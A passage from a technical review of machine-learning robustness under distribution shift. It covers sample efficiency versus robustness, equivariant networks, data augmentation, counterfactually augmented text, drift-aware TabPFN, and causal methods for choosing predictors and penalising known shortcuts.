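Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tested this idea on 14 datasets from three tasks: judging whether one sentence implies another, deciding whether a review is positive, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. They compared models that differed in one of three ways:

- **Prompts.** They either fine-tuned BERT in the standard way or phrased the task as text for it to complete.
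- **Size.** They fine-tuned five sizes of BERT.
- **Pretraining data.** They fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

Models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy, so Liu and colleagues compared models at the same ID accuracy. They trained each model on subsets of the training data of different sizes and interpolated between the results. In the table, "more robust" means better average OOD performance than a model with the same ID performance.

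| Change | Sentence implication | Reviews | Finding answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | More robust with little data | More robust with little data | Not tested |
| Larger model | Little change | More robust | Little change |
| More pretraining data | More robust | More robust | Little change |

Increasing model size and pretraining data improved data efficiency on every task, but improved robustness on only some. Prompts improved both, but their advantage disappeared after about 1,000 training examples for sentence implication and 130 for reviews. Prompted models with no training examples were no more robust than those with a few, so avoiding the training distribution altogether brought no extra benefit.

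The averages also hide differences between test sets. When Liu and colleagues trained BERT on single sentences from film reviews and tested it on whole reviews, larger models were less robust. Their ID accuracy rose, but they were no better at handling longer texts. In question answering, more pretraining data didn't make models more robust on average, but it did make them more robust on biomedical questions.

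Even with "little change," a larger model can be useful after a shift, because its OOD accuracy may rise along with its ID accuracy. This happened when Tu and colleagues tested larger models on misleading word overlap.

Later work also gave mixed results. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, tested more than 20 language models and concluded that scaling alone did not make them adequately robust. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) reports a prompt-based method that was more data-efficient and more robust, with the same accuracy on ordinary inputs. However, that study measured robustness to inputs deliberately altered to fool the model, which is a different problem from handling data from a new hospital or a new year.

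These models are small by current standards. Liu and colleagues also didn't test in-context learning, in which a model receives examples in its prompt and its weights stay the same.

### Shortcuts can save data too

Using a spurious feature can be a data-efficient way to fit the training distribution. Suppose a picture has one yes-or-no input for whether the background is grass and four for the animal's shape. An unknown rule determines which half of the 16 possible shapes are cows. In training, all the shapes are equally common, every cow stands on grass and no other animal does.

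A learner that uses only the background can label every training picture once it has seen one cow and one other animal, which takes three random pictures on average. A learner that uses only shape, and assumes nothing about the rule, needs to see all 16 shapes, which takes about 54 on average. The background learner is much more data-efficient, but it gets every picture wrong if cows and other animals swap backgrounds.

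Data efficiency can also help a model avoid a shortcut. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied a linear model that we can apply to film reviews. Let X₁ be how favourable the wording is, X₂ the film's genre and Y the review's rating. A hidden variable Z affects both wording and genre:

X₁ = Z + u₁

X₂ = Z + u₂

Y = X₁ + u₃

Z and the three noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. Ordinary regression gives genre no weight if the learner measures the wording exactly. When there is some measurement error, genre provides extra information about the true wording. The table shows the weights with unlimited data.

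| Variance of the error in measuring wording | Weight on wording | Weight on genre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Very large | 0 | 0.50 |

Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents text imperfectly, which has much the same effect as measurement error. If so, a method that helps the network represent the wording more accurately from the same examples should make it rely less on genre, while one that mainly helps it recognise genre should make it rely on genre more. Both methods could look equally data-efficient on the training distribution, which may be why Liu and colleagues found no general link between data efficiency and robustness.

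So it's more useful to ask what assumption makes a method data-efficient, and whether that assumption still holds after the shift.

### Built-in symmetry

Some networks are designed so that rotating the input always rotates the output in the same way. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, define this property, called equivariance, as

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every input x and every transformation g in some set, such as all rotations. If the output is a class label, which rotation doesn't affect, the condition becomes f(g·x) = f(x), and the network is called invariant.

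For example, there are 16 possible 2×2-pixel black-and-white pictures, so 2^16 = 65,536 functions label each picture 0 or 1. If we group pictures that are rotations of one another by quarter turns, we get six groups. A rotation-invariant function gives every picture in a group the same label, so there are only 2^6 = 64 such functions. A learner restricted to these functions needs six labelled pictures, one from each group, instead of 16.

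The restriction also provides robustness to rotation. Suppose the correct label y rotates with the input, and the loss ℓ stays the same if we rotate both the prediction and the label. The loss on a rotated example is then

ℓ(f(g·x), g·y) = ℓ(g·f(x), g·y) = ℓ(f(x), y)

The first step uses equivariance and the second uses the invariance of the loss. Every rotated example therefore has exactly the same loss as the original, even if the training data contained only one orientation.

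*LieAugmenter* (2025) proves a bound on how much the loss can rise when a network is only approximately equivariant. If changing a prediction by one unit changes the loss by at most L, the average loss rises by at most L times the average distance between f(g·x) and g·f(x), which measures the network's departure from equivariance.

*Efficient, Equivariant Predictions of Distributed Charge Models* (2026) compares two small networks, one ordinary and one equivariant, trained on points that all lay in one plane. On points in arbitrary three-dimensional positions, the ordinary network couldn't reach a loss as low as the equivariant one. The ordinary network could eventually learn the task from randomly rotated examples, but this usually takes more data and longer training.

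The proof covers only the transformations built into the network. If the new inputs aren't rotations of the old ones, equivariance doesn't determine the network's loss on them. A model of molecules could be perfectly equivariant and still fail on a chemical element it never saw in training. Rotating a photograph turns the cow and the grass together, so a network that relies on grass to recognize cows can be perfectly rotation-invariant, but it could still miss a cow on a beach.

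### Does built-in symmetry still help with more data?

From Sutton's argument, we might expect plain networks to learn symmetries themselves, given enough data and computation. Brehmer and colleagues tested this by training models to predict how solid objects move and collide. They compared an ordinary transformer with one equivariant to rotations, reflections and changes of position.

The equivariant model had about half the ordinary model's loss at every computing budget across a thousandfold range. Its advantage was much larger with small datasets, but the ordinary model became equally data-efficient when it trained for thousands of passes on randomly transformed copies of the examples. The budgets are measured in theoretical operations. Training times for the same number of operations could differ by up to tenfold, and the equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently.

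In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found an advantage that grew with scale. They trained four types of network on up to 34 million examples to predict molecules' energies and the forces on their atoms. When the amount of data, D, was the limiting factor, the loss was roughly proportional to D^(−β). The last column follows from this formula.

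| Network | β | Fall in loss with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotational symmetry | 0.31 | 51% |
| EGNN (uses equivariant vectors) | 0.39 | 59% |
| GemNet-OC (uses distances and angles) | 0.50 | 68% |
| eSEN (uses more detailed geometric features) | 0.75 | 82% |

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also added a penalty to the plain network's loss for errors on randomly rotated copies. This slightly improved its data efficiency but didn't make its loss fall faster with computing power. In another test, they trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes. Training on randomly rotated copies kept the plain network from overfitting, but the gap between it and eSEN kept growing with computing power.

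The two studies used different tasks and networks, so we can't tell why the advantage grew in only one of them. Other developers have moved away from built-in symmetry. According to *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), the developers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, dropped the equivariant design of AlphaFold 2, as did the developers of several other scientific models. They found that a simpler network that needs less compute could perform similarly when trained on transformed copies of the data.

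Both scaling studies measured loss on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. They are evidence that symmetry saves data and computation, but they don't test robustness to anything beyond the symmetry itself.

### When the symmetry doesn't hold

Rotating a 6 half a turn produces a 9, so a fully rotation-invariant network can't distinguish the two. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) calls a symmetry "incorrect" if it forces wrong answers on inputs that occur, and "extrinsic" if it only relates those inputs to ones that never occur. An incorrect symmetry always harms learning, but an extrinsic one may help.

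*Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (2025) tested both kinds in simulations. In one, the training data contained only positive values of x, but the relation to be learned was symmetric around zero. Building in the symmetry improved predictions for negative values without worsening those for positive values. When the relation wasn't symmetric, the error rose gradually as the violation grew and stayed concentrated where the symmetry failed.

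Even an extrinsic symmetry can reduce accuracy. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) gives an example with four points in three dimensions. If a linear model's answer must stay the same when the third coordinate changes sign, the model has to ignore that coordinate. For two of the 16 ways to label the points, such a model classifies at most three points correctly, even though the training and test points are identical.

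### Data augmentation

Data augmentation can give a model the same knowledge that is built into a rotation-invariant network, but through examples instead of a restriction. For example, a developer can rotate a photograph of a cow and keep the label "cow". *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) found that equivariant models still did better than models trained with augmentation on a small physics task. But augmentation can express knowledge that would be hard to build into a network, such as the fact that a cow is still a cow against a different background.

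Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) explain this in causal terms in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*. If the alteration doesn't affect the true relation between input and outcome, augmentation is equivalent to an intervention on the input. It can then reduce the bias from hidden common causes, provided it changes the spurious features. For example, pasting cows onto random backgrounds breaks the correlation between cows and grass, but rotating photos of cows on grass doesn't.

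They also propose minimising

E[(Y − E[h(GX) | G])²] + α · E[(Y − h(GX))²]

where h is the predictor, G is the random alteration, such as an angle of rotation, and GX is the altered input. With squared loss, this is equivalent to anchor regression with the alteration as the anchor and γ = 1 + 1/α. A small α therefore protects against stronger alterations than the developer actually applied.

### Counterfactually augmented data

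For text, it is harder to write a program that changes only the spurious features. Kaushik and colleagues had earlier proposed asking people to edit the texts instead. An editor receives a text and its label, then revises the text so that the opposite label applies, making no unnecessary edits. The result is called counterfactually augmented data.

A simple classifier trained on the original film reviews treated "horror" as one of the most negative words and "romance" as one of the most positive. An editor who turns a negative horror review into a positive one leaves the word "horror" in place, so it appears with both labels. Classifiers trained on the original and revised reviews together gave such words little weight and did better on tweets and on Amazon and Yelp reviews. The editors used their causal knowledge when deciding what to change, so they didn't have to list the spurious features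 or draw a causal graph.

Kaushik and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing words with random ones. Their simple classifier, trained on 1,700 film reviews, was 87.8% accurate on new film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp. When they replaced the passages that people had marked as evidence of the sentiment, accuracy fell by about 11 points on film reviews and 29 points on Yelp. When they replaced the rest of the text, accuracy fell by about 10 points on film reviews but rose by 1.5 points on Yelp. The unmarked text therefore helped the classifier on film reviews but slightly hurt it on Yelp.

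Results were similar but weaker for judging whether one sentence implies another. Replacing the marked words lowered out-of-distribution accuracy by 21.3 to 31.5 points, compared with 2.3 to 5.5 points for replacing the unmarked words.

Human judgement seems to be important. In another experiment, programs rewrote positive reviews as negative ones and vice versa. The simple classifier was 3.7 to 17.8 points less accurate on Yelp when trained on these rewrites than when trained on the human edits.

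### Incomplete edits

Edits remove a spurious relation only to the extent that they cover it. Suppose 80 of 100 horror reviews are negative. If editors revise all 100 to reverse their sentiment, the originals and revisions together contain 100 negative and 100 positive horror reviews, and the genre no longer predicts the label. If they revise a random half, the data contain 90 negative and 60 positive ones. Horror reviews are still negative 60% of the time, so the word "horror" still helps a classifier predict the label.

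The linear model of reviews gives a similar result. When the error in measuring the wording has a variance of 1, regression gives genre a weight of 0.20. Random changes to genre with a variance of 1 lower this weight to about 0.13, and changes with a variance of 5 lower it to 0.05, but only unlimited variance would lower it to zero.

Incomplete edits can also teach a model to ignore useful evidence. Suppose a review reads "An awful film. I checked my watch twice." If the editor changes only "awful" to "excellent", the sentence about the watch appears once with each label. A classifier trained on many such pairs would learn that checking one's watch is unrelated to the label, and would miss a negative review with no stronger words. The editor's instructions don't prevent this mistake, because changing one adjective may be enough to reverse the label.

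A team of editors may also miss a shortcut. If negative reviews are longer because angry customers write more, and the editors shorten the reviews they make positive, the original and revised reviews together would keep the correlation between length and label. Revising every review without changing its length would instead balance the labels at each length.

### Tabular models trained on random causal systems

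TabPFN, one of the tabular foundation models mentioned earlier, uses causal models in another way. As Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, describe it, its developers generate artificial datasets as follows:

1. Draw a random structural causal model, including its graph, the weights on its connections and the functions that produce each variable.
2. Choose some of the variables at random as inputs and another as the label.
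3. Draw random noise and calculate all the variables to produce one example, then repeat this to fill a table.

A transformer receives some of the rows with their labels and learns to predict the labels of the others. After training on millions of such tables, it can make predictions for a real table in one step.

This training approximates Bayesian prediction:

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, φ) · p(φ | D)

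Here D is the labelled part of the table, and the sum runs over all the causal models φ the generator could have drawn. Models that fit D better get more weight. The inductive bias therefore comes from the generator, and developers can change that bias by generating different data.

TabPFN isn't a causal predictor in the sense used earlier. Its label can be any variable in the graph, so its inputs may be causes of the label, effects of it or neither, and it learns to use whatever predicts best. In the original version, the labelled rows and the rows to predict come from the same causal model, which helps TabPFN learn from few examples but doesn't specifically train it to handle a shift.

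### Adding drift to the causal models

Helli and colleagues changed the generator so that the causal models drift over time. They select a few connections in each graph, and a second random causal model takes time as input and determines how the weights on those connections change. The transformer receives labelled rows from earlier periods and has to predict the labels of later ones. The changes can produce covariate shift, label shift or concept shift, depending on where the selected connections are in the graph.

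The assumption that only a few mechanisms change comes from causal theory, but the method uses it to predict changes rather than to avoid unstable inputs. In the earlier disease example, suppose the test wears out, so its sensitivity c falls from 3 to 2 to 1 over three years. Ordinary regression on the pooled data gives weight to both exposure and the test result. If c falls to 0 in the fourth year, the regression's error is 1.50, while a model that predicts the fall ignores the test and has an error of 1. But if c stays at 1, the regression's error is only 0.67, while the model that wrongly predicted the fall still has an error of 1.

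Helli and colleagues tested their model on eight synthetic datasets and ten real ones, always predicting later periods from earlier ones. The table compares its result with the best competing result on each measure. Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

| Measure after the shift | Synthetic: best competitor | Synthetic: Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Real: best competitor | Real: Drift-Resilient TabPFN |
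|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.665 | 0.754 | 0.712 | 0.736 |
| AUC | 0.749 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Calibration error | 0.164 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.062 |

The gains were large on synthetic data but much smaller on real data, where the difference in AUC was within the margin of error. Helli and colleagues suggest that the synthetic shifts were stronger on average and that real shifts are more complex and harder to extrapolate. The generator may also resemble the synthetic tests more closely than the real ones. On real data, the model's AUC was 0.887 for the training period and 0.822 for later periods, so most of the shift's effect seems to have remained.

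The clearest improvement on real data was in calibration. The model became less confident about later periods, which is useful even when it can't predict what will change. Its in-distribution accuracy on real data was slightly lower than that of the best version of the original TabPFN (0.814 compared with 0.822). The developers had also tuned it for OOD performance on 12 other datasets, eight of them real, so the causal generator wasn't its only source of information about shifts.

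### Tests on later periods and new groups

*Beyond IID* (2026), by Purucker and colleagues, is a broader test of tabular foundation models, but it doesn't include the drift-resilient version. They selected 142 of 1,128 candidate datasets and split each into training and test sets according to its intended use. Some test sets were random, some came from a later period, and some contained groups, such as hospitals or customers, that didn't appear in training.

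In a comparison with eight traditional methods, three foundation models, including TabPFN-2.6, did best on small datasets and random test sets. They significantly outperformed every traditional method on half of the datasets, and at least one of them matched the best traditional method on another 20%. But they generally did worse than tuned traditional methods on groups not seen in training and on datasets with more than 100,000 training rows.

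When Purucker and colleagues accounted for dataset size and other properties, the effect of new groups was significant, but the effect of later periods no longer was. Later periods had also seemed to be a weakness at first, but 57% of the datasets with a later test period had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. Here too, high data efficiency didn't guarantee an advantage under every shift.

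The comparison ranks methods and doesn't measure how much accuracy each loses after a shift. A foundation model could fall in the ranking on new groups even if its accuracy didn't drop, because its competitors did better. The foundation models also weren't fine-tuned, while the best traditional results came from tuning and combining several models.

Data preparation also affects the results. For tests on new groups, the researchers either removed the column that identified each group or replaced it with a numerical summary. TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially when they left the data unchanged, so the main results probably understate its performance.

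The weakness may arise because TabPFN's original generator draws every row of a table from one causal model, while rows from the same hospital share influences that differ between hospitals. Purucker and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Helli and colleagues suggest extending their generator to shifts between places, which would test more directly whether better causal assumptions help with new groups.

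## When is an assumption worth more than extra samples?

The number of examples a causal assumption can replace depends on where those examples would come from. We can work this out exactly for a severe shift in the disease example, where the new hospital's test has a reversed scale (c = −1 instead of 1). Suppose all the variables are normally distributed and the models have no constant term. With n labelled patients, the average squared error at the new hospital is

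- 3.5 + 2/(n − 3) for regression on both inputs, trained at the old hospital
- 1 + 1/(n − 2) for the causal predictor, which uses only exposure, trained at the old hospital
- 0.5(1 + 2/(n − 3)) for regression on both inputs, trained at the new hospital.

| Labelled patients | Both inputs, old hospital | Exposure only, old hospital | Both inputs, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.50 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
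| 6 | 4.17 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 3.79 | 1.13 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 3.52 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Regression on both inputs never gets below 3.5, however many patients from the old hospital are added, so here the causal assumption is worth more than unlimited source data. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) adds that task-specific knowledge can sometimes supply causal information that even infinite training data lack.

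Six patients from the new hospital are worth more than the assumption, even if the old data have already determined the causal predictor exactly. But the developer has to train on them separately, because adding them to a million old patients would barely change the regression.

With more inputs, retraining takes more labels. Let p be the number of inputs, and let R be the causal predictor's error divided by the lowest error possible with all the inputs at the new hospital. If ample source data have already fixed the causal predictor, regression on m new patients has a lower average error once

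m > p + 1 + p/(R − 1)

In the disease example, p = 2 and R = 2, so m must be more than 5. With 100 inputs, the developer needs more than 201 labelled patients if R is still 2, and more than 1,101 if ignoring the other inputs raises the error by only 10% (R = 1.1).

As with the weather stations, unlabelled examples can help. Exposure affects the test result only through the disease, so the slope for predicting the test result from exposure equals c. A developer who knows this, and knows that only c has changed, can estimate c without labels and correct the weights. With 100 unlabelled patients, the average error would be about 0.51, roughly the same as for regression on 100 labelled patients.

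### Choosing a model takes fewer labels than training one

Suppose the developer has already trained both predictors at the old hospital and keeps the one with the smaller total squared error on a few new patients. This picks the causal predictor 77% of the time with one labelled patient, 93% with three and 97% with five. With 100 inputs, these percentages would stay the same if the two models' errors kept the same distributions, but retraining would take more than 200 labels.

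*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a general theory for linear regression. In this theory, a developer has many source examples, a few labelled target examples and several candidate sets of inputs, each of which might have the same relation to the label in the source and target data. The developer uses the source data to train one model on each set.

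Better causal knowledge usually means a shorter list. Someone who knows the causal graph and which mechanisms have changed may need only one set, while someone who knows nothing has to list all 2^d subsets of the d inputs. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Split the target examples in half. Fit an ordinary regression to the first half, and keep only the candidates whose predictions are close to it. If there are none, return the regression.
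2. Use the second half to form a weighted average of the remaining candidates that is nearly as accurate as the best of them.
3. Drop any candidate whose predictions are far from this average, and repeat step 2 until no more candidates drop out. Return the average. If every candidate would drop out, return the closest one instead.

Step 1 guards against "negative transfer", where using the source data gives a worse model than ignoring it.

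### What the theory guarantees

Kostin and colleagues measure a model's excess error, which is how far its target error lies above that of the best linear model. With unlimited source data, their main theorem says that, with high probability,

excess error ≤ the smaller of C·d/n and ε + Δ_max

Here n is the number of target labels, C is a constant and ε is the excess error of the best candidate. Δ_max is the largest gap in error between the best candidate and any candidate the procedure can't reliably reject. If the best candidate is very accurate, Δ_max is at most of order (log K)/n, where K is the number of candidates left after step 1. Δ_max is zero if every other candidate is worse than the best by more than that. Limited source data add an error that shrinks roughly as the square root of d divided by the number of source examples.

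With d inputs, regression on target data needs about d/ε labels to reach an excess error of ε. When the candidates differ enough, the new procedure needs a number of labels that grows slightly faster than d but doesn't depend on ε. For 100 inputs and ε = 0.01, that is a few hundred labels instead of about 10,000, ignoring constants. The saving is largest for a developer who wants high accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover the case of 100 inputs and only five labels, though five may be enough in an easy case like the one above.

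The new procedure's careful averaging matters when the candidates' errors are close. Picking the model with the lowest error on n target examples is guaranteed to work only if the candidates' errors differ by at least about 1/√n, while the new procedure needs a difference of only about 1/n. With 100 labels, these differences are 0.1 and 0.01. In the hospital example, the two errors differed by 2.5, so picking the model with the lower error was good enough.

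Kostin and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. Suppose two candidates' target errors differ by Δ and the developer has at most 1/(16Δ) labels. For any rule that picks one of them, there is a problem on which it picks the worse one at least 7/16 of the time. If Δ = 0.01, a choice based on six labels may be little better than chance. A second theorem gives a similar limit for every possible algorithm, including those that average the candidates. But the choice is hard only because the candidates are similar, so picking the worse one adds only 0.01 to the target error.

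### Two causes and two symptoms

Their main example is predicting skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The source and target populations have different skin tones, which changes one of the symptoms, but the developer may not know whether the other has changed too. In the numerical version, the label is the sum of the two causes plus noise, and each symptom is the label plus noise. Each cause and noise term has variance 1. In the target population, both causes and one symptom shift by t, while the other symptom's mechanism stays the same. The table gives the target error of models trained on unlimited source data.

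| Inputs | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cause only | 2 | 3 | 6 | 27 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 3.11 |

Using all four inputs is best until t reaches about 1.2. After that, both causes and the stable symptom are best.

The first row shows the risk of knowing only some of the causes. If a developer has two source populations that differ only in the first cause, invariant causal prediction correctly identifies that cause and returns nothing else. The resulting model is the worst in the table because its errors depend on the average level of the missing cause. Restricting a model to an incomplete list of true causes can therefore be much worse than not restricting it, which may partly explain why Nastl and Hardt's smallest feature sets did so badly. With the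 same two populations, IRM and two related methods learn the same model as ordinary training.

Kostin and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for linear models with additive shifts. A set of inputs with a stable relation to the label has the same error at every t, while the error of almost any other set grows in proportion to t². The number of labels needed to reject the unstable sets therefore falls as 1/t², down to the minimum the theorem requires. Larger shifts don't make it easier to choose between two stable sets, such as those in the second and third rows.

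They simulated the procedure with four and eight target labels, using three lists: the best stable set and the full set of inputs, the eight sets that include the first cause, and all 16 sets. The three lists gave nearly the same error for small shifts and for large shifts, where all of them approached 0.5. The list mattered for medium shifts, especially with only four labels. There the procedure did worse than the stable model, generally by more when the list was longer.

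So causal knowledge was most useful in the middle range, where the shift was large enough to harm some models but too small for a few labels to show which ones. Under a large shift, eight labels could replace that knowledge. The procedure still relied on some set of inputs having a stable relation to the label, but it didn't require anyone to know which set.

### Tests on a light tunnel and on genes

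The real data came partly from a "light tunnel", a box of lamps, filters and sensors built so that researchers know its causal graph. Kostin and colleagues trained models to predict one sensor's reading, using 10,000 examples from each of three conditions, then changed another part of the tunnel. Ordinary regression on the source data had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. The new procedure had low error with few target labels and did better than simple selection as the number of labels grew.

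In another test, models predicted the brightness of the lamps from camera pictures. The researchers trained 21 candidate linear models on CLIP's image features, using ERM, IRM and group DRO on different combinations of three source conditions. When trained on all three conditions, the methods produced very similar models with high target errors. Only the new procedure successfully moved from the best candidate, when there were few target labels, to a model trained on target data as labels accumulated. Simple selection sometimes did worse than training on the target labels alone.

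Another experiment used data on gene activity to predict one gene from nine others. Invariant causal prediction accepted no set of inputs, so the list contained all 512 possible sets. The experiment therefore tests how well the procedure works without causal knowledge, and the theory suggests that it can work without such knowledge when the shift is large.

The researchers chose target conditions with strong shifts, so these experiments provide little evidence about mild ones. The theorem also assumes linear models and bounded variables. The procedure needs two constants that control how readily it rejects candidates, and the values that worked best in practice don't necessarily meet the theorem's conditions.

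### Penalising a known shortcut

A list of input sets is little use for photographs, but developers may know which shortcut worries them, and their training data may record it. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) uses such a record, for example a label for whether each picture's background is grass or beach. The model needs these labels only during training.

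The causal assumption is that the animal and the background both affect the picture but don't affect each other. The two may still be correlated, and this correlation may change in any way after training.

The first part weights each training picture by P(y)P(v)/P(y, v), where y is the label and v the background. Suppose half of the pictures show cows, 90% of the cows and 10% of the other animals stand on grass, and the rest stand on beaches. A cow on grass then gets a weight of 0.56 and a cow on a beach gets a weight of 5. In the weighted data, the background carries no information about the animal. The method requires some pictures of every combination of animal and background, so it wouldn't work in the original cow example, where no cow stood on a beach.

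The second part, which also uses the weights, penalizes differences between the network's internal representations of pictures with grass and pictures with beaches. The penalty is zero if the representations have the same distribution in both groups.

For a linear model, this shrinks the set of available functions by limiting the model's weight in the background direction, which is the average grass picture minus the average beach picture. If the penalised difference is at most τ, that weight is at most τ divided by the length of the background vector. At τ = 0, the model can't use that direction at all. This resembles declaring x2 irrelevant in the cow example, which reduced 256 functions to 16.

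The smaller class also improves the sample bound. Makar and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can fit random labels. The lower it is, the closer a model's error on new examples must be to its training error. Let A be the largest allowed size of the weights, and let B_v and B_r be the largest sizes of the inputs in the background direction and in all other directions. With n examples, the bounds on the complexity are

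without the penalty: A√(B_r² + B_v²)/√n

with the penalty, at τ = 0: A·B_r/√n

If B_v is three times B_r, the penalised model reaches the same bound with a tenth of the examples. The smaller class still contains the best predictor whose error doesn't depend on the background, so the restriction doesn't reduce accuracy on the weighted data. Under some further conditions, the error after any change in the correlation is also less than 2τ above the error on the weighted data. The same assumption therefore improves both data efficiency and robustness.

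The tenfold saving comes from comparing two upper bounds for data in which label and background are uncorrelated, so a real network could save more or less. Correlated data also need unequal weights, which make the estimates noisier.

### Birds and chest X-rays

Makar and colleagues first tested the method on pictures of water birds and land birds placed on water or land backgrounds. When birds and backgrounds were uncorrelated in training, the penalised models did better than the alternatives both in and out of distribution, even though there was no shortcut to remove. This advantage disappeared when the backgrounds were less carefully selected. When 90% of the training birds appeared on the matching background, the full method was the most robust, especially far from the training distribution.

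They also trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They selected the training images so that 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia, which made sex a possible shortcut. After the shift, half of each group had pneumonia. The table gives the average AUC over five splits of the data.

| Training method | Same distribution | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
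| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Using both parts gave the best performance after the shift and barely reduced performance in distribution. However, the researchers created the correlation themselves and knew exactly which shortcut to penalise. They acknowledge that choosing the shortcut takes judgement about the problem.

Researchers still use the same causal picture for language models. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of predicting someone's occupation from a biography, with gender as the shortcut. A language model rewrites only the names and pronouns. This also requires a developer to know the shortcut and its possible values in advance.

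### What a wrong assumption costs

If the developer in the disease example gets the causal direction wrong and keeps the test result instead of exposure, the model's error is 0.67 at the old hospital and 6 at the new one. Regression on both inputs has an error of 3.5 at the new hospital, so the wrong restriction is worse there than no restriction. At the old hospital, however, it looks better than the correct restriction, which has an error of 1. A few labels from the new hospital protect well against this mistake, since five labelled patients would favour the correct predictor about 99% of the time.

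A developer can also identify the right shortcut but penalise it in the wrong way. A perfect detector labels grass and beach pictures "cow" equally often in the weighted cow data, but in the unweighted data it labels 90% of grass pictures and 10% of beach pictures "cow". Without the weights, a strict penalty forces these two rates to be equal, so the detector must mislabel at least 40% of the training pictures.

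Makar and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models. In the X-ray results, using only the penalty instead of only the weights lowered the in-distribution AUC from 0.86 to 0.75 and made almost no difference after the shift.

Comparing backgrounds within each label avoids the problem, because the penalty then applies only if the model treats cows on grass differently from cows on beaches. A perfect detector incurs no penalty, even without any weights. In the experiments, this version did worse than the full method, possibly because it had to compare very small groups of pictures.

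But the same separate comparison can be wrong when the input causes the label. Suppose two websites publish equally favourable film reviews, but readers of site A rate films more generously than readers of site B. A favourably worded review has a 90% chance of a high rating on site A and 50% on site B. An unfavourable one has a 50% chance on site A and 10% on site B. The readers' generosity may change later, so the developer wants a model that uses only the wording.

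If half of the reviews on each site are favourable, such a model predicts a high rating equally often on both. But among films that did get a high rating, it predicts a high rating for 64% on site A and 83% on site B. A penalty that compares the sites within each label would therefore push the model away from the right answer, while a penalty on the overall difference would have no effect.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) formalizes this problem. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if its answer would stay the same had the irrelevant factor been different, for instance if the same review had appeared on the other site. Developers rarely have both versions, so the researchers derive conditions to check in ordinary data. Like Behnam and Wang, they warn against using a method suited to one causal structure on a different one. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process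 is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) takes a similar position, as its title indicates.

Even a developer who knows the full causal graph may not be able to rule out many sets of inputs. Kostin and colleagues construct an example in which all the inputs are effects of the label and any of them may shift. With ten such inputs, each of the 1,024 possible sets is the best choice for some shift. The developer can't tell from the graph which shift has happened, and so needs target data to choose.

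### Which conditions favour which approach

| Condition | What it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small shift | All inputs and more source samples | Inputs that aren't causes still improve predictions |
| Large shift in the label's effects, with the label's own mechanism unchanged | A correct causal restriction | More source samples can't correct outdated weights |
| Change in the label's own mechanism | Labelled target examples | Predictions from the causes become wrong too |
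| Incomplete or doubtful list of causes | All inputs, or several candidate models compared on target labels | Leaving out one cause can be worse than no restriction |
| Known shortcut, with some counterexamples in training | Weights and a penalty that fit the causal structure | They make better use of rare counterexamples |
| Known shortcut, with no counterexamples | New examples that break the correlation, or removing the shortcut from the inputs | Weights can't replace missing combinations |
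| Unknown shortcut | Data from many different environments | Some may contain counterexamples that nobody thought to look for |
| Unlabelled target data and well-understood mechanisms | Estimating what changed and correcting the model | The causal model links the change to the inputs |
| A few target labels | Choosing among models trained on source data | This takes few labels if the models' errors differ clearly |
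| Many more target labels than inputs | Training on the target data | The model can learn the new relation directly |
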